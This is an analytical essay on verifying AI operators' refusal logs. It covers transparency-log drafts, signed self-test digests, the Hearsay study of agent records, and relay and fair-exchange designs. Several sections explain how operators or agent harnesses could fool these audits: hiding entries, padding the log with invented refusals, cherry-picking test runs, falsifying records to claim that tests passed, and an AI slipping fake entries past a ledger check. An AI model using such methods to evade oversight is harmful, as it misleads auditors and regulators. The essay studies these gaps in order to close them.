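To prove that the log contains the eighth entry, the service has to supply only three hashes: the hash of the seventh entry, the joint hash of the fifth and sixth, and the joint hash of the first four. A checker hashes the eighth entry herself, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

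The service sends this receipt to the operator, but the draft does not require the operator to pass it on. A chemist whose question was blocked might therefore have no record of it, unlike the voters in Preston, who went home with a code for their ballots.

### Two versions of the same log

A valid proof shows only that an entry is in one version of the log. To help an operator hide a dangerous answer from a regulator, the service could keep one version with the ATTEMPT and GENERATE entries for that answer and another without them. A researcher who received the answer and asked whether it was logged would get a valid proof from the first version. The regulator would get the second, in which every signature and hash is also correct. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation.

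The researcher and the regulator could expose it by comparing roots. If the service has signed two different roots for a log of the same length, the two signatures prove it cheated. If one log is longer, they can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the longer log begins with everything in the shorter one. Kamimura recommends that checkers exchange signed roots, and also suggests registering entries with several services or publishing fingerprints of the log elsewhere. If nobody compares roots, the two versions can go unnoticed indefinitely, as Ann and Ben's shared code did.

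Kamimura's draft doesn't require the transparency service to be independent of the operator. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that expired in October, does require this for logs of actions taken by AI agents. It warns that the protection against tampering is void if the operator also runs the service. Both drafts acknowledge that they offer no protection if the operator and the service collude.

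### The rule applied to ten requests

Kamimura calls the central check the completeness invariant:

attempts = denials + generations + errors.

Suppose an operator receives ten requests. It refuses three and answers six, and one fails because of a server fault. One of the six answers explains how to make a weapon, and the operator wants to hide that answer or at least make its own record look stricter.

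| What the operator does | Attempts | Denials + generations + errors | Does the rule hold? | Refusal rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything correctly | 10 | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 | Yes | 30% |
| Logs the weapon request but not its outcome | 10 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No | 30% |
| Never logs the weapon request | 9 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Yes | 33% |
| Removes the weapon request together with its outcome | 9 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Yes | 33% |
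| Logs the weapon answer as a refusal | 10 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | Yes | 40% |
| Invents ten more requests and a refusal for each | 20 | 13 + 6 + 1 = 20 | Yes | 65% |

The rule detects only missing outcomes, but it is still useful, especially for catching accidents, such as a program crashing after it answers a request but before it records the answer. The auditor has to match identifiers as well as compare totals, because the totals would also match if one attempt had no outcome and another had two. The transparency service doesn't do this check.

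An attempt without an outcome doesn't prove cheating either, because the request may still be waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura sets no deadline and only recommends that operators document how long outcomes normally take. A dishonest operator could also close the entry by recording an ERROR. Reuters' reporters, who got unexplained failures from Grok, would have struggled to dispute that label.

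### Requests that never reach the log

If the operator never creates an ATTEMPT, the log contains nothing for an auditor to match. Recording attempts before the safety check is supposed to make it harder to leave them out selectively. But the draft only requires the operator to create the entry before the check, not to register it. For basic use, Kamimura suggests registering entries once a day, which would give the operator up to a day to look at the outcomes and discard entries with embarrassing ones. Even the strictest suggested setup allows a delay of seconds, which could be long enough to see a refusal like the one in Kamimura's example, which took one second.

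An AI operator could follow ElectionGuard's order of events more closely by waiting for a receipt for the ATTEMPT before running its filter. The operator could still read the prompt and drop the request at intake, but it would have to do so before seeing what the model would answer.

SCITT grew out of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a company can register some statements and withhold others, and they advise users not to accept a statement without a receipt. An AI user's software could likewise refuse to display replies that have no receipt. This would protect users who want a complete log, but a person looking for weapon instructions would use other software, because an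 unlogged answer is just as useful to them.

The log protects an entry better once the operator has registered it. If the service is honest and checkers have kept earlier roots, the operator can't later remove the weapon request and its outcome. A company that came under investigation in March, for example, could not rewrite its January refusals. But the operator can still delete both entries before registering them, which has the same effect as never logging the request.

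Emirdag numbers the entries consecutively so that a deletion leaves a gap, and argues that a gap would reveal suppression even if the recording software were compromised. This is true only if the software assigns a number before it suppresses the entry. If it ignores an action altogether, the next action gets the next number, leaving no gap.

### Padding the log with refusals

Invented entries can make a filter look more effective, as well as raise the overall refusal rate. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a weapon, and the filter stops 90 of them. If the operator invents 900 more such requests and records a DENY for each, it can report that it stopped 990 out of 1,000. Its apparent success rate rises from 90% to 99%, although ten people still got help.

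The operator might be able to do this without writing any false entries. Its staff could send the 900 requests themselves, perhaps as routine safety tests, and the filter would really refuse them. The draft has an optional field for a pseudonym of the person or organisation making the request, but the operator assigns the pseudonyms, and the draft has no equivalent of College Park's poll books.

### The draft's own limits

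Kamimura acknowledges several of these gaps. The January 2026 version, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, warned that the log could not prove that it was complete. Yet the August version still said that creating the ATTEMPT before the safety check "prevents selective logging where only 'safe' requests are recorded", which contradicts that warning.

Version 04 drops the word "prevents" and says instead that recording attempts early makes selective logging detectable among the attempts the operator registered. It also notes that an operator can remove an attempt together with its outcome without breaking the completeness rule. The August version had suggested trusted hardware to prevent omissions completely, but version 04 adds that such hardware would not by itself establish that every request was logged.

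The stronger claim had also appeared in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), a related February draft by the company AILEX and Kamimura's organisation. Its summary described a completeness rule "guaranteeing no selective logging", but a rule that compares only the entries in a log cannot guarantee that.

The refusal draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and has no official standing. It expires on April 27, 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. The IETF has approved SCITT but not this draft. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside the VeritasChain Standards Organization, with which Kamimura is affiliated. That organisation has published a prototype but has not assessed it against the draft's entry format. No regulatory, judicial or audit proceeding has accepted a package of these entries as evidence.

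### A hash in place of the request

Kamimura forbids operators to store the prompt in the log, which might otherwise become a collection of harmful material, so the log keeps only the prompt's hash. An auditor who drew the DENY from Kamimura's example would see a category, a score and the hash, but couldn't tell whether the user had asked to undress a colleague or to retouch a holiday photograph.

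She therefore couldn't judge whether the refusal was right, or use the betting methods from election audits to check the operator's error rate. The operator could also pad the log more easily. It wouldn't have to write fake prompts, because the hash of random characters looks just like the hash of a real prompt.

A user who saved her prompt could hash it and search the log for that hash, if the operator allowed it. The text would have to match exactly, and the draft doesn't specify whether the hash also covers stored memory or instructions that the operator adds. The search works because the hash includes no random number, but for the same reason, anyone with access to the log can test guesses about what users asked.

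The ban on storing prompts seems to apply only to the log, so the operator could keep the text elsewhere and show it to auditors in confidence. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes and record each time a person looked at the data. If the company allowed it, an auditor could read a request within those 30 days and check that its hash matched the one in the log.

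Kamimura recommends keeping log entries for at least six months in the basic setup and at least five years in the strictest. Once Anthropic had deleted the text, an auditor could compare most of those entries with it only if the user had kept a copy.

### Where a rerouted request belongs

Even with the full text, an auditor may not know which outcome to expect when a weaker model answers in place of the one the user chose, as in the chemist's case. When Fable 5 launched in June, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's filters flagged. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and described an answer from Opus as a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable.

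Kamimura's draft requires exactly one outcome for each attempt but doesn't define one for a request rerouted to another model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests and its filter flags 50. A weaker model answers 40 of those, and the other 10 end in refusals. The operator could count the 40 rerouted requests in at least three ways.

| How the operator logs a rerouted request | Attempts | Denials + generations | Refusal rate |
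|---|---|---|---|
| As a refusal | 1,000 | 50 + 950 | 5.0% |
| As an answer | 1,000 | 10 + 990 | 1.0% |
| As two attempts, one refused and one answered | 1,040 | 50 + 990 | 4.8% |

All three satisfy the completeness rule. An operator could choose the higher rate to impress a regulator or the lower one to attract customers, without inventing any requests. To compare two companies' rates, an auditor would need to know how each company counted.

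The draft's only field for the model's name could also mislead her. That field is in the ATTEMPT, which the system creates before the filter runs, so it would name Fable even if Opus wrote the reply. Operators may add their own fields to the outcome, but the draft doesn't require one naming the model that answered.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes other awkward cases. A filter can stop a reply after the customer has received part of it. This would have to be logged as either a refusal or an answer, even if the part already sent contained the dangerous instructions. When a developer has turned on automatic switching, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those requests aren't declined, so they carry no refusal notice, but the user doesn't get the model she asked for.

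Ordinary refusals can also end up in different categories. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats. A filter's refusal comes with the stop reason "refusal", a failed input or copyright check returns an error code, and the model's own refusal arrives as normal text. An operator that logged requests by format would record these as DENY, ERROR and GENERATE. Anthropic's June 2026 billing guide instead says that the model's own refusals also carry the stop reason "refusal". The two pages may describe different versions of the service, but an auditor would need to know which convention applied to each entry.

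When a switch happens, Anthropic already tells the developer which model declined, which model took over and, where available, the category of the refusal. A log could record the same details under a separate outcome for rerouted requests. It still wouldn't reveal a covert safeguard like the one Anthropic withdrew in June, because an operator could record a deliberately weakened answer as an ordinary GENERATE.

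### Signed reports of the operator's own tests

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), a draft, covers software that controls what autonomous AI agents may do, such as whether an agent can change the rules it operates under. In this approach, the operator attacks its own system and publishes a signed report, called a refusal digest, instead of logging customers' requests.

Each attack runs on a new, isolated copy of the system. In one test, an attacker tries to pass an illegal amendment to the rules. The digest contains a description of the attack, the rule that should stop it, the system's exact error message, and the complete record of events during the test. It also lists the events that a successful attack would have produced, such as "AmendmentRatified". Anyone with the operator's public key can check the signatures and confirm that the record contains none of those events.

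A digest can be valid even if an attack succeeded, because an honest operator is supposed to publish its failures too. So readers have to check the signature and also compare the number of attacks with the number of refusals.

A dishonest operator could record one good run and publish it again every week. To prevent this, every digest contains a 32-byte number called a seed. A public formula uses the seed to set the identifiers in each test and the order of some steps, but the attacks stay the same. If the operator puts a new seed on an old record, the identifiers won't match. Sabey also recommends deriving each seed from the previous digest, which links the reports in a chain.

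However, the operator chooses the first seed and can calculate the later ones. It could carry out 52 runs on one good day, date them a week apart and publish one each week. Every digest would have a different seed and a matching record. A public random number that nobody could predict would prevent this.

Sabey argues that an operator gains nothing by trying many seeds, because the system has to refuse the attacks whatever the seed is. This is reasonable for software that applies fixed rules, but a language model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. If a model refused each of ten attacks 90% of the time, it would refuse all ten in about 35% of runs. An operator could get a perfect report after about three runs on average and publish only that one.

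The deeper weakness is self-attestation, meaning that the operator vouches for its own tests. Volkswagen's software had to detect when someone was testing the car, but an operator that runs its own tests already knows when they are happening. Sabey acknowledges that a digest doesn't prove who ran the attacks or whether the tested copy matched the one customers use, and that it provides no evidence about behaviour between runs. Sabey suggests that future versions could have an independent party run the attacks and add its own signature, and could identify the exact software under test.

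## Hearsay: what a log shows when only the operator writes it

An operator that follows Sabey's scheme runs its own tests and writes the only account of them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider can learn from such an account. They released the study in September and have since extended it. It concerns AI agents, models that act by calling tools, for instance to run a command or edit a file. A program called a harness carries out the model's calls and records the run. The researchers call a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the program that wrote it.

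A survey of sixteen agent programs with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only a log that the program itself writes. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no checkable record. The human reviewers checked other parts of the survey, so this finding rests on the models' reading of the code.

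The researchers tested five of the programs on fourteen coding tasks. They made 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used with only three of the programs.

### A valid hash chain over false entries

Dai and colleagues gave one program, aider, a hash chain over its own record and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, which claimed every test had passed. The chain was still valid in all 28 runs.

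The chain would have exposed someone who edited the record a day later, because it protects the record's integrity, but it cannot establish completeness.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for agents that publishes its fingerprints on a public blockchain. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering of recorded events, but the paper lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal". *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity from 0, for no protection, to 3, for signed entries, so an operator that dropped requests before logging them could still earn a 3.

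### What readers noticed

A careful reader might still spot a false record. Dai and colleagues gave the records to three AI models, from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In 74% to 91% of runs, the models identified the software fault that the agent had worked on, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. So the records were informative as long as they were true.

The researchers then altered each of 115 records in one place by removing, changing or inventing an entry. They refined the alterations until a model shown both copies side by side did little better than chance at picking the altered one, so clumsier tampering would probably be easier to notice.

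Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. DeepSeek's model also detected 49% but wrongly flagged 20%. Google's model detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Even Sonnet's warnings would be of limited use where tampering is rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in twelve of its warnings would be correct.

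Omissions were especially hard to spot. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. DeepSeek's model called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 11 of 14 faithful ones. Sonnet's figures were 7 of 14 and 5 of 13. Sonnet caught the invented paragraph in all 14 records that contained it. The paragraph reported a test run for which the record showed no output, which gave a reader reason to doubt it. DeepSeek's model could not tell these records from faithful ones, and called 11 of 14 unfaithful in each group.

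The models also overrated their evidence. Sonnet classified 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, but the true share was 69%. For Google's model, the figures were 96% and 41%.

### A ledger outside the program

An agent program has to call the model, and it has to start processes and change files to get anything done. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of activity from outside the program. They passed all traffic between the program and the model through a relay that the program did not control, and they logged processes and file changes separately. They call the keeper of this outside record a "second writer".

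They compared the ledger with the program's record in both directions. An entry that appeared only in the ledger had been left out of the record, and one that appeared only in the record had been invented or changed, unless it was text that the program legitimately writes itself, such as an error notice.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules of comparison before making the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The table also includes results for the hash chain and for Sonnet, which come from other runs.

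| Alteration | Exposed by the program's own hash chain | Noticed by Claude Sonnet 5 | Exposed by the outside ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry removed | 0 of 14 | 39% | 29 of 30 |
| Entry changed | Not tested | 39% | 16 of 17 |
| Entry invented | 0 of 14 | 66% | 19 of 19 |

The check for invented and changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. That result alone is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, or somewhat more, since the runs covered only fourteen tasks. An earlier test shows why it mattered to set the rules beforehand. Under the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they read those records and added exceptions, it flagged one.

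The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to slip a false entry past the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. A clash attack exploits the same weakness in elections by using one published ballot to satisfy two voters. A stricter rule, under which each ledger entry could account for only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

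A second writer can record only what reaches it. In another experiment, the program changed the output of failing tests to say that they had passed, and it both showed the false result to the model and wrote it in the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. The log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the test program had reported a failure to the operating system.

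The relay added only about a millisecond per model call, and the ledger took up less than three times as much space as the records.

### Omissions that nobody planned

The comparison also correctly identified missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These 15 came from SWE-agent, a widely used program that the researchers had run exactly as released.

SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several at once, or adds a setting that SWE-agent does not accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In a full count, the records of 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5 were missing at least one call. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing, 35 of them because of these rejections. Each record looked complete, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because they had the ledger. Of all 365 unaltered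 records that they compared with the ledger, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

A crash can have the same effect. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a service that works more like an AI operator's. It allows or denies requests to let an agent act and writes each decision into a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw configured the database to report an entry as saved slightly before it reached the disk, then crashed it in each of five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log. Every chain was still valid because losing the newest entries only made it shorter. Shaw found the losses by comparing the log with the clients' own records.

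The service normally waits until an entry is on disk before it answers. Shaw tested this setting with 155,946 requests over 70 runs, most of which included deliberate faults, and found every decision that clients had received in the log. The log also contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. An honest log of refusals could likewise include some that no user saw, so a dishonest operator could explain invented refusals the same way.

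Waiting for the disk also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain handled about 58 decisions a second. A service with a billion requests a day receives about 11,600 a second, so it would need faster machines or about 200 chains of that speed.

A deployed chat assistant has reportedly had gaps of this kind too. According to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, an outside researcher told Microsoft of a flaw that let users get summaries of files without an audit log entry, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

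### Three possible verdicts

These cases show that a valid log can be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that such a log alone can never confirm a claim about everything an agent did.

They first define a checkable claim. It must name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "We refused every such request" does not meet these requirements. "From March 1 to 31, our app refused every request that version 3 of our weapons policy forbids" is better, but the operator would still have to name the records and the rule.

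An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every action it covers, and all of those actions complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the operator received two forbidden requests in March, refused both and logged both refusals. Now suppose it also received a third forbidden request that month, answered it and left it out of the log.

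An auditor who has only the log sees the same two refusals whether March had two requests or three, so any rule she applies must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there were three requests, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two. A sound rule never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one, so it must return "undecidable".

Zhao and colleagues extend this to any set of evidence. If a violating action could always be added to the history without changing any independent record, the claim cannot count as supported under any sound rule. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because the missing request was never entered in them. Depositing fingerprints of the log with an outsider does not help either, because they cover only the entries the operator chose to submit. The auditor could read every entry and still be unable to tell whether the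 violation happened.

The same reasoning applies to a weaker claim, such as that the model refused at least 99% of forbidden requests, so an auditor of refusal rates also needs an outside count.

### Why one exception is enough

A claim about every request is much easier to refute. If the operator answered a forbidden request on March 6, the claim is false no matter how it handled the others. The auditor therefore doesn't need a complete log to refute the claim, but she needs to know that the record of that answer is genuine.

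Some violations take more evidence to prove. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An email with no logged approval disproves the claim only if the log of approvals is complete, because otherwise the approval might be in the missing part. A dangerous answer is usually enough by itself to prove that a refusal policy was broken, but if the policy made exceptions for approved researchers, the auditor would also need a complete list of them.

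The table applies the three verdicts to the operator's claim about March.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The operator's log has a valid hash chain and marks every forbidden request in it as refused | Undecidable |
| A user produces a screenshot of a forbidden answer | Undecidable, because she could have faked it |
| A user produces a forbidden answer from March with the operator's signature on the whole exchange | Contradicted |
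| The operator's own log contains a forbidden answer | Contradicted |
| An outside record contains a forbidden request that the log lacks, but not the reply | Undecidable unless another record shows a forbidden answer |
| A complete outside record of requests and replies shows that the app refused every forbidden request | Supported |

The operator's log is useful mainly as evidence against the operator. Zhao and colleagues assume that an operator may leave actions out of its records but never invents them, so an entry that shows a violation counts as proof of it. Entries that show only refusals cannot confirm the operator's claim that its model refuses, because the operator may have left out the violations. Similarly, in the Dutch case against xAI, one video cast doubt on assurances that no number of refused test requests could have proved.

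An operator could instead claim a refusal rate, which a single case couldn't refute, but that would give less assurance to anyone worried about a single dangerous answer.

### What the second writer would have to see

Zhao and colleagues' conditions are necessary for support but not sufficient. Their model assumes that the second writer accurately records everything that passes through it and that the operator cannot alter those records. Support also requires that no request can bypass the second writer. If the second writer colludes with the operator, or if some requests bypass it, the auditor again has evidence that fits two possible histories.

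The method assumes that the operator never adds invented actions to its log. Invented refusals can't make a false claim about every request look true, but they would distort a refusal rate. Zhao and colleagues also say that records cannot settle whether a rule was followed if the rule depends on the meaning of a text, so somebody would still have to judge whether a question about a toxin was forbidden. The email example is made up for teaching, and nobody has yet tested the method on real claims.

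Dai and colleagues ran their experiments under favourable conditions. The agents worked on coding tasks for at most seven minutes, and the researchers kept the ledger themselves. In the runs with GPT-5.5, they also isolated the programs so that the relay was the only route to the model.

A company that runs a chat service controls the program, the model and the network between them, so a ledger kept on that network would be another record written by the operator. The researchers checked their own ledger against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and the two matched exactly. The provider's copies would not be an independent check if the provider were the company under audit.

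A second log writer for a chat service would have to operate at intake, as either a relay or the users' own software. If it covered every user, it could expose dropped requests, invented requests and false outcomes. It could not show which filter had blocked a request or which model had written the reply, because it would record only requests and replies.

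## Disputes over requests that were never logged

If a voter says her vote is missing from the published list and the election authority says she never cast one, a judge who has only the list can't tell who is right. Similarly, an AI user can't use the operator's log alone to prove that her request was left out, and an honest operator can't use it to disprove an invented complaint.

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2020), in *Dispute Resolution in Voting*, identify when a third party can settle such a dispute. They require that an honest voter can prove to anyone that her ballot is missing, and that no voter can make an honest authority appear dishonest. They also require timeliness, meaning that by the end of the election either the list contains the voter's ballot or she has evidence against the authority. An authority that loses a ballot through a software error also counts as dishonest.

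### What a judge needs

The judge can consider only the published list, evidence that someone submits and messages that outsiders witnessed. These may look the same whether the voter stayed at home or the authority discarded her ballot, in which case the judge can no more settle the dispute than an auditor who has only the operator's log. Believing every voter would let anyone discredit an honest authority, while ignoring every unproven complaint would let a dishonest authority discard ballots at will.

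Signed confirmations solve part of the problem. In MixVote, a system that Basin and colleagues analyse, the authority signs each ballot it receives and sends it back to the voter. If a signed ballot is missing from the list, the authority is at fault. But the authority could accept a ballot and send nothing back, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the voter had voted.

Basin and colleagues proved that timeliness depends on strong assumptions. The ballot needs a reliable path to the authority, on which no attacker can drop messages, and the voter's device must at least forward what she enters. Outsiders must also be able to witness ballots or confirmations, or everyone must trust the voting machines to keep a true record. The only alternative is a reliable path back to the voter and an authority that always replies.

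A polling station can meet these conditions, partly because other voters would notice if staff kept turning someone away. Ordinary internet voting can't meet them, because an attacker on the network can drop a ballot without anyone seeing it happen.

As with internet voting, the operator of an AI service can accept a request, give no receipt and later say that nothing arrived. Its app could even drop the request before sending it. A user can just as easily complain about a request she never sent.

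The opposite dispute arises when the authority lists a ballot that a voter says she never cast. She can't prove that she sent nothing, so Basin and colleagues suggest requiring each ballot to be signed by a different eligible voter. AI users could sign their requests too, which would stop an operator from attributing invented requests to real people. But AI services have no equivalent of a public voter list, so an operator could invent the users as well as the requests.

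### Why signed receipts aren't enough

Trading a request for a signed receipt is a form of fair exchange, in which either both sides get what they want or neither does. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, describe the same trade in certified email, where the sender wants a receipt and the recipient will give one only after receiving the message.

Two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange by themselves. A message gives new information only to its recipient, so no single message can give both the user her receipt and the operator the request. One of them gets what they want first and can then stop. Adding messages may change who has this advantage but can't remove it. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, credits this argument to Even and Yacobi in 1980.

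Encryption only shifts the dispute from whether the request arrived to whether the key did. Suppose the user sends an encrypted request, waits for a signed receipt and then sends the key. The operator can't withhold receipts for embarrassing requests, because it has to sign before it can read them. Once it has the key, though, it can read the request and claim that the key never arrived.

Fair exchange can fail even if nobody cheats. Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999, according to Torabi Dashti and Mauw, that two parties can't guarantee it when one of them might crash and messages can take any length of time to arrive. A user waiting for a receipt can't tell a slow operator from one that has crashed, so she doesn't know when to give up. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that even with guaranteed delivery times, fair exchange requires a party that everyone trusts in advance.

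A signed receipt proves that the operator acknowledged a request, but the lack of a receipt doesn't show whether a request was made. An operator could issue receipts for a million harmless requests and withhold the receipt for a request that got a dangerous answer.

The simplest remedy is a trusted third party that collects both items and passes them on only when it has both. This party has to handle every exchange, so researchers developed "optimistic" protocols, including one by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner that needs the third party only when one side cheats or crashes. An AI user could similarly send her request straight to the operator and turn to a witness only if no receipt arrived.

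This would help a chemist who wanted to complain, but it wouldn't give an auditor a count of all requests. According to *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), optimistic protocols assume that both participants want the exchange to succeed. If both wanted to keep a dangerous answer secret, neither would call the third party. To count such requests, the third party would have to handle every exchange.

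### A relay that counts requests

An independent relay could do this job. One possible design has five steps:

1. The user's software adds a fresh random number to the request and encrypts both so that only the operator can read them.
2. The relay records the time and a hash of the encrypted package, and gives the user a signed receipt.
3. The relay forwards the package to the operator.
4. The operator returns an encrypted reply, together with a signed commitment to the package's hash and the outcome.
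5. The relay records the commitment and a hash of the reply, then passes both messages to the user. If nothing arrives by a fixed deadline, it marks the request as unanswered.

Suppose the chemist's package reaches the relay at 10:00 and the deadline is 10:05. The table shows how a judge who trusts the relay could settle the possible disputes.

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The relay has no record of the request, and the chemist has no receipt from it | Her complaint fails |
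| The relay forwarded the request but had no outcome by 10:05 | The operator failed to answer, deliberately or through a fault |
| The relay has a signed outcome that the operator's log lacks | The operator left the request out |
| The operator committed to "refused", but the chemist decrypts the recorded reply and shows an answer | The operator recorded the wrong outcome |
| The log contains a request that the relay never saw | The operator invented the request or received it by another route |

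The relay's record replaces the receipt that the operator withheld. Pagnia and colleagues call an item "generatable" if the third party can supply it when one side doesn't. A receipt can be generatable, so the relay could show that the operator ignored the chemist. It couldn't give her the operator's answer, which isn't generatable.

For requests that wait for a human reviewer, the operator could sign a provisional outcome and meet a later deadline for the final one.

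### An existing relay that can't read requests

The standard *Oblivious HTTP* (Thomson and Wood, RFC 9458) already provides part of this design. A user's software encrypts each request so that only the destination server can read it, then sends it to a relay. The relay receives the user's network address but forwards the request from its own, so the server doesn't receive the user's address. Different organisations must run the relay and the server, because an organisation that ran both could link each request to the address it came from.

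WhatsApp uses this arrangement for some AI features. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a third-party relay that hides users' network addresses from Meta. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed WhatsApp's message summary feature, identifies the relay's operator as Fastly, an internet infrastructure company.

Auditing refusals with such a relay's count is an idea inferred from how the standard works, and it is not a deployed practice. Thomson and Wood designed the standard for privacy, and it doesn't require signed outcomes or deadlines.

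Some of the standard's features would suit an auditor. Each encrypted request contains a fresh random value, so the relay could recognise an exact copy. Each relay address forwards to only one gateway, which makes it easier to keep separate counts for different operators. The relay can't alter the encrypted contents, though it can refuse to forward them. The standard could also make surprise audits harder to detect, because the operator can't use network addresses to link an auditor's requests, but this advantage would be lost if the encrypted requests included an account name.

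Chat services using RFC 9458 could no longer show a reply as the model writes it, because the user's software can't decrypt the reply until all of it has arrived.

### Proving what a server replied

Users can gather some evidence without a relay or the operator's cooperation. TLS, the encryption protocol that normally carries web traffic, lets a user confirm that a reply came from the right server, but the server doesn't sign the data for anyone else to check. *DECO* (2019) explains that the user and the server share secret keys, so the user could forge a transcript that appears genuine.

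TLSNotary prevents this by adding a third party, the notary, to the user's side of the connection. The notary withholds its shares of the keys during the session, so the user can't operate the connection alone. She commits to the transcript, and the notary signs the commitment without learning the text or which server she contacted. She can later reveal selected parts to a journalist or a court. The connection looks ordinary to the server, although its timing might reveal the notary's involvement.

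In principle, Reuters' reporters could have used such a tool to prove that Grok's servers had sent them the 74 sexualised images. A similar proof that a model answered one forbidden request could refute its operator's claim that it refused them all, even if the operator had signed nothing.

The proof would still cover only an exchange that the user chose to preserve, so it couldn't establish a refusal rate. It wouldn't show what the operator wrote in its log, which filter checked the request or which model wrote the reply. The user could also mislead people by hiding part of the conversation, for example by revealing a violent passage but not her earlier request for a scene in a novel.

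A dropped request is still hard to prove. The transcript may show that the user's software sent the request, but not that the operator's server received it. If the server returned an error message, the user could prove that, but not why it did so. The judge also has to trust the notary, because a user who secretly controlled the notary would again hold all the keys.

### How the relay could fail

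A relay that colludes with the operator could make a false log look complete. If both deleted the same 629 requests from their records, the relay's count would still match the operator's log. Even without collusion, the company running the relay might hesitate to report an important customer. Fastly sells its *Oblivious HTTP Relay* commercially, so an audited company could be paying the business that counts its requests.

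Users could expose some deletions by comparing their relay receipts with a public list of the relay's hashes, though most would probably never check. They could also choose among several relays, so that no single company controlled the whole count.

A relay could also cheat the operator. If it colluded with a competitor, it could record requests it never forwarded and make the operator appear to have ignored them. Requiring the operator to acknowledge every package wouldn't solve this, because the relay and the operator would then have a fair-exchange problem of their own. If an acknowledgement were missing, the judge couldn't tell whether the relay had failed to deliver the package or the operator had failed to sign for it.

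#### Requests that bypass the relay

Suppose 95% of requests pass through the relay and the rest come from business customers with direct connections. An auditor could check a claim about the relayed requests. But the operator would know which requests the relay had counted, and could apply a strict filter to those and a lax one to the others.

To cover the whole service, the operator would have to accept requests only through relays. Outsiders could test whether its public servers rejected direct requests, but they couldn't rule out a private connection for selected customers. Companies that also sell their models through other firms' cloud services would need relays there too.

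#### Retries and automated requests

Thomson and Wood forbid software to resend a failed request automatically unless it has a clear sign that nobody processed or forwarded the original. A broken connection doesn't count as a clear sign. But a user can still resend the request manually. The software then encrypts it afresh, so the relay can't match it to the original and counts it as a new request.

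The totals can still match if the operator logs every package separately, but retries affect the refusal rate. Suppose 1,000 people each send one request and the operator refuses 50 of them. If those 50 people each try twice more and fail, the log contains 150 refusals among 1,100 requests. The operator has refused 5% of the people but 13.6% of the requests.

The number of packages may not match the number of questions, either. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the app uses the relay and then opens a secure session with a protected server. If a user can ask several questions in one session, counting sessions would undercount requests.

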